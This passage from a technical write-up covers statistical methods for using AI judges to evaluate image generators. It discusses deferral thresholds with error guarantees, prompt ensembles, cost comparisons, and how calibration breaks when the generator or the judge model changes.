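$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\},$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ cases if each has a probability $R$.

3. If $R^+$ is no higher than $\alpha$, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

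The judge then agrees with people on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the cases it decides, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order prevents the procedure from picking whichever one did best by chance.

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, a threshold with 100 labelled cases above it passes if the judge made at most five errors on them. If the judge made none, 22 cases are enough. The 20 labels in the main MMB experiment would be too few for this guarantee, even if the judge got all of them right. Accepting only the unanimous verdicts of Kohli's text-only panel would also fail. The panel made 29 errors in 319 such verdicts, and a panel with a true error rate of 10% would do at least that well about a third of the time.

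Jung and colleagues tested the method on text only, with 500 labels and 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, it decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. Choosing GPT-4 Turbo's threshold without the margin for sampling error met the target in only 47.5% of splits, and accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 met it in 42.0%. The accepted cases were also easier for people. On chatbot answers, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted cases, compared with 82% on rejected ones.

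The method also saves money by trying cheaper judges first. Each case went to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if the confidence was too low, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if it was still too low. On chatbot answers with a target of 80% agreement, this decided 77.6% of the cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 Turbo for everything.

Their measure of confidence is a form of prompt ensemble. The judge receives the same instruction up to five times, each time with a few examples labelled by a different human annotator, and the method averages its probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. When the examples had random labels, ECE still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating different people.

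The guarantee covers the accepted cases as a group, so it can fail for one style of image, just as prediction intervals can miss their coverage target for bad answers. Dorner and colleagues point out that computing a generator's average from the accepted cases alone introduces a new bias if the judge abstains more often on some models' outputs than on others.

### Costs for 1,000 image pairs

Suppose a developer needs verdicts on 1,000 pairs of generated images and pays $0.50 for each human label and $0.01 for each call to the judge. People label 200 random pairs, which are used to set a confidence threshold. Of the other 800 pairs, the judge's confidence passes the threshold on 60% with a single prompt and on 70% with an ensemble of ten wordings. In both cases, the judge is wrong on 10% of the pairs it decides, and people decide the rest. These figures are invented but plausible for a judge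 that is right about 80% of the time.

| | People only | Single prompt | Ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judge decides | 0 | 480 | 560 |
| Pairs people decide | 1,000 | 520 | 440 |
| Cost of human labels | $500 | $260 | $220 |
| Cost of judge calls | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Total cost | $500 | $270 | $320 |
| Expected wrong verdicts | 0 | 48 | 56 |

Here, "wrong" means different from the human label. The ensemble saves $40 in labels but costs $90 more in calls, so it would have to raise coverage by more than 22 points to pay for itself. At $2 per label, the ensemble would be cheaper overall, at $980 compared with $1,050 for the single prompt. It would also be cheaper if calls cost little enough. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) used an open judge that processed about nine images a second on two H100 processors. At that speed, the 2,000 images here would take under four minutes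 with one wording and under 40 minutes with ten.

The formal guarantee would reduce the savings. With 200 labels and 60% coverage, about 120 labelled pairs lie above the threshold, and to meet the guarantee the judge could make at most seven errors on them. A judge with a true error rate of 10% would typically make 12, so the developer would need a stricter threshold and would send more pairs to people.

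If the developer wants only the rate at which one generator beats the other, deferral is unnecessary. Combining the 200 labels with the judge's verdicts through PPI++ would estimate a win rate near 50% to within 5.8 points for $110. Labelling all 1,000 pairs would narrow the margin to 3.1 points for $500. *Imagen 3* (2024) reports that Google's developers collected 2,500 ratings for each comparison of two generators, and 366,569 in all. At $0.50 per rating, the full set would cost about $183,000.

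There seems to be no published account of a company using these corrections or guarantees with a multimodal judge in a deployed product, so the savings in practice are unknown.

### When the image generator changes

A new generator may produce a different share of good images, and the methods differ in how well they cope. Suppose the developer from the earlier example improves the generator until 60% of its images are good, while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now passes 62% of them. Error-rate correction with the old labels gives

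$$\frac{0.62 + 0.8 - 1}{0.7} = 60\%,$$

which is right. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 11 points and gives 51%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is only about 40%, because half of it rests on the old generator's human labels. This robustness is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer error-rate correction, despite its wider margins.

It holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* shows that they may not. The table also includes the untrained base model, for which another multimodal model picked the best of 16 images per prompt.

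| | Trained generator | Best of 16 from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Good images that the judge passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Bad images that the judge passed | 18.8% | 34.7% |
| Human acceptance rate | 75.9% | 70.4% |

Suppose a developer had measured the error rates on the trained generator and reused them for the base model. The corrected rate for the base model would be

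$$\frac{0.771 - 0.188}{0.950 - 0.188} = 76.5\%,$$

slightly ahead of the trained generator, although people put it 5.5 points behind. Using the base model's own error rates would bring the estimate down to 70.3%. The judge's errors changed even though the prompts were identical.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same kind of failure with text-only judges. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead as 14.9 points. The judge was barely better than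 chance at recognising Gemma's mistakes, and no correction worked well.

Fiedler recommends comparing $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ between models before sharing error rates. This check needs many labels. With 50 good and 50 bad labelled images from each generator, and error rates like those in the earlier example, the difference in $J$ has a margin of error of about 0.2. A check of that size could easily miss the difference of 0.16 found in the image study. Fiedler also warns that a difference compatible with zero isn't enough to justify sharing error rates, particularly when two models are nearly tied.

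Recalibrated confidence and deferral thresholds can also become unreliable when the generators change. If two new generators are closer in quality than the old ones, their pairs are harder to judge, and a confidence of 0.91 that was accurate on the old pairs may now be too high. In Jung and colleagues' text-only test, the method still met its target in more than 90% of splits, with slightly lower coverage, when the chatbots in the labelled sample were entirely different from those under evaluation. But both groups mixed several chatbots from the same collection, which is a milder change than moving to a single new image generator.

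### When the judge changes

When the developer replaces the judge, everything fitted to the old judge's answers becomes invalid, including temperatures, thresholds, error rates and the weights of a prompt ensemble. A temperature of 2 may suit one model but make the next one underconfident, and a threshold of 0.95 may accept half the cases from one model and nearly all from another. Changing the prompt or reasoning effort can have similar effects, so the developer should treat the changed judge as a new one.

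The human labels remain valid, because people's opinions of the stored images don't depend on the judge. As Fiedler notes, the developer can run the new judge on the same labelled items and fit everything again. For 200 pairs and ten wordings, that takes 2,000 calls, which cost $20 at the price above, compared with $100 for new labels. This works only if the developer has kept the images and captions along with the labels. If the new model no longer returns token probabilities, the developer has to switch to another measure of confidence before refitting.

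When the judge model changes, old and new results aren't directly comparable unless the new judge also grades the old images. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early text-only study, predicted that absolute scores would shift more than pairwise verdicts. A developer who tracks a generator's average score over time therefore has more to regrade than one who only records which of two versions is better.
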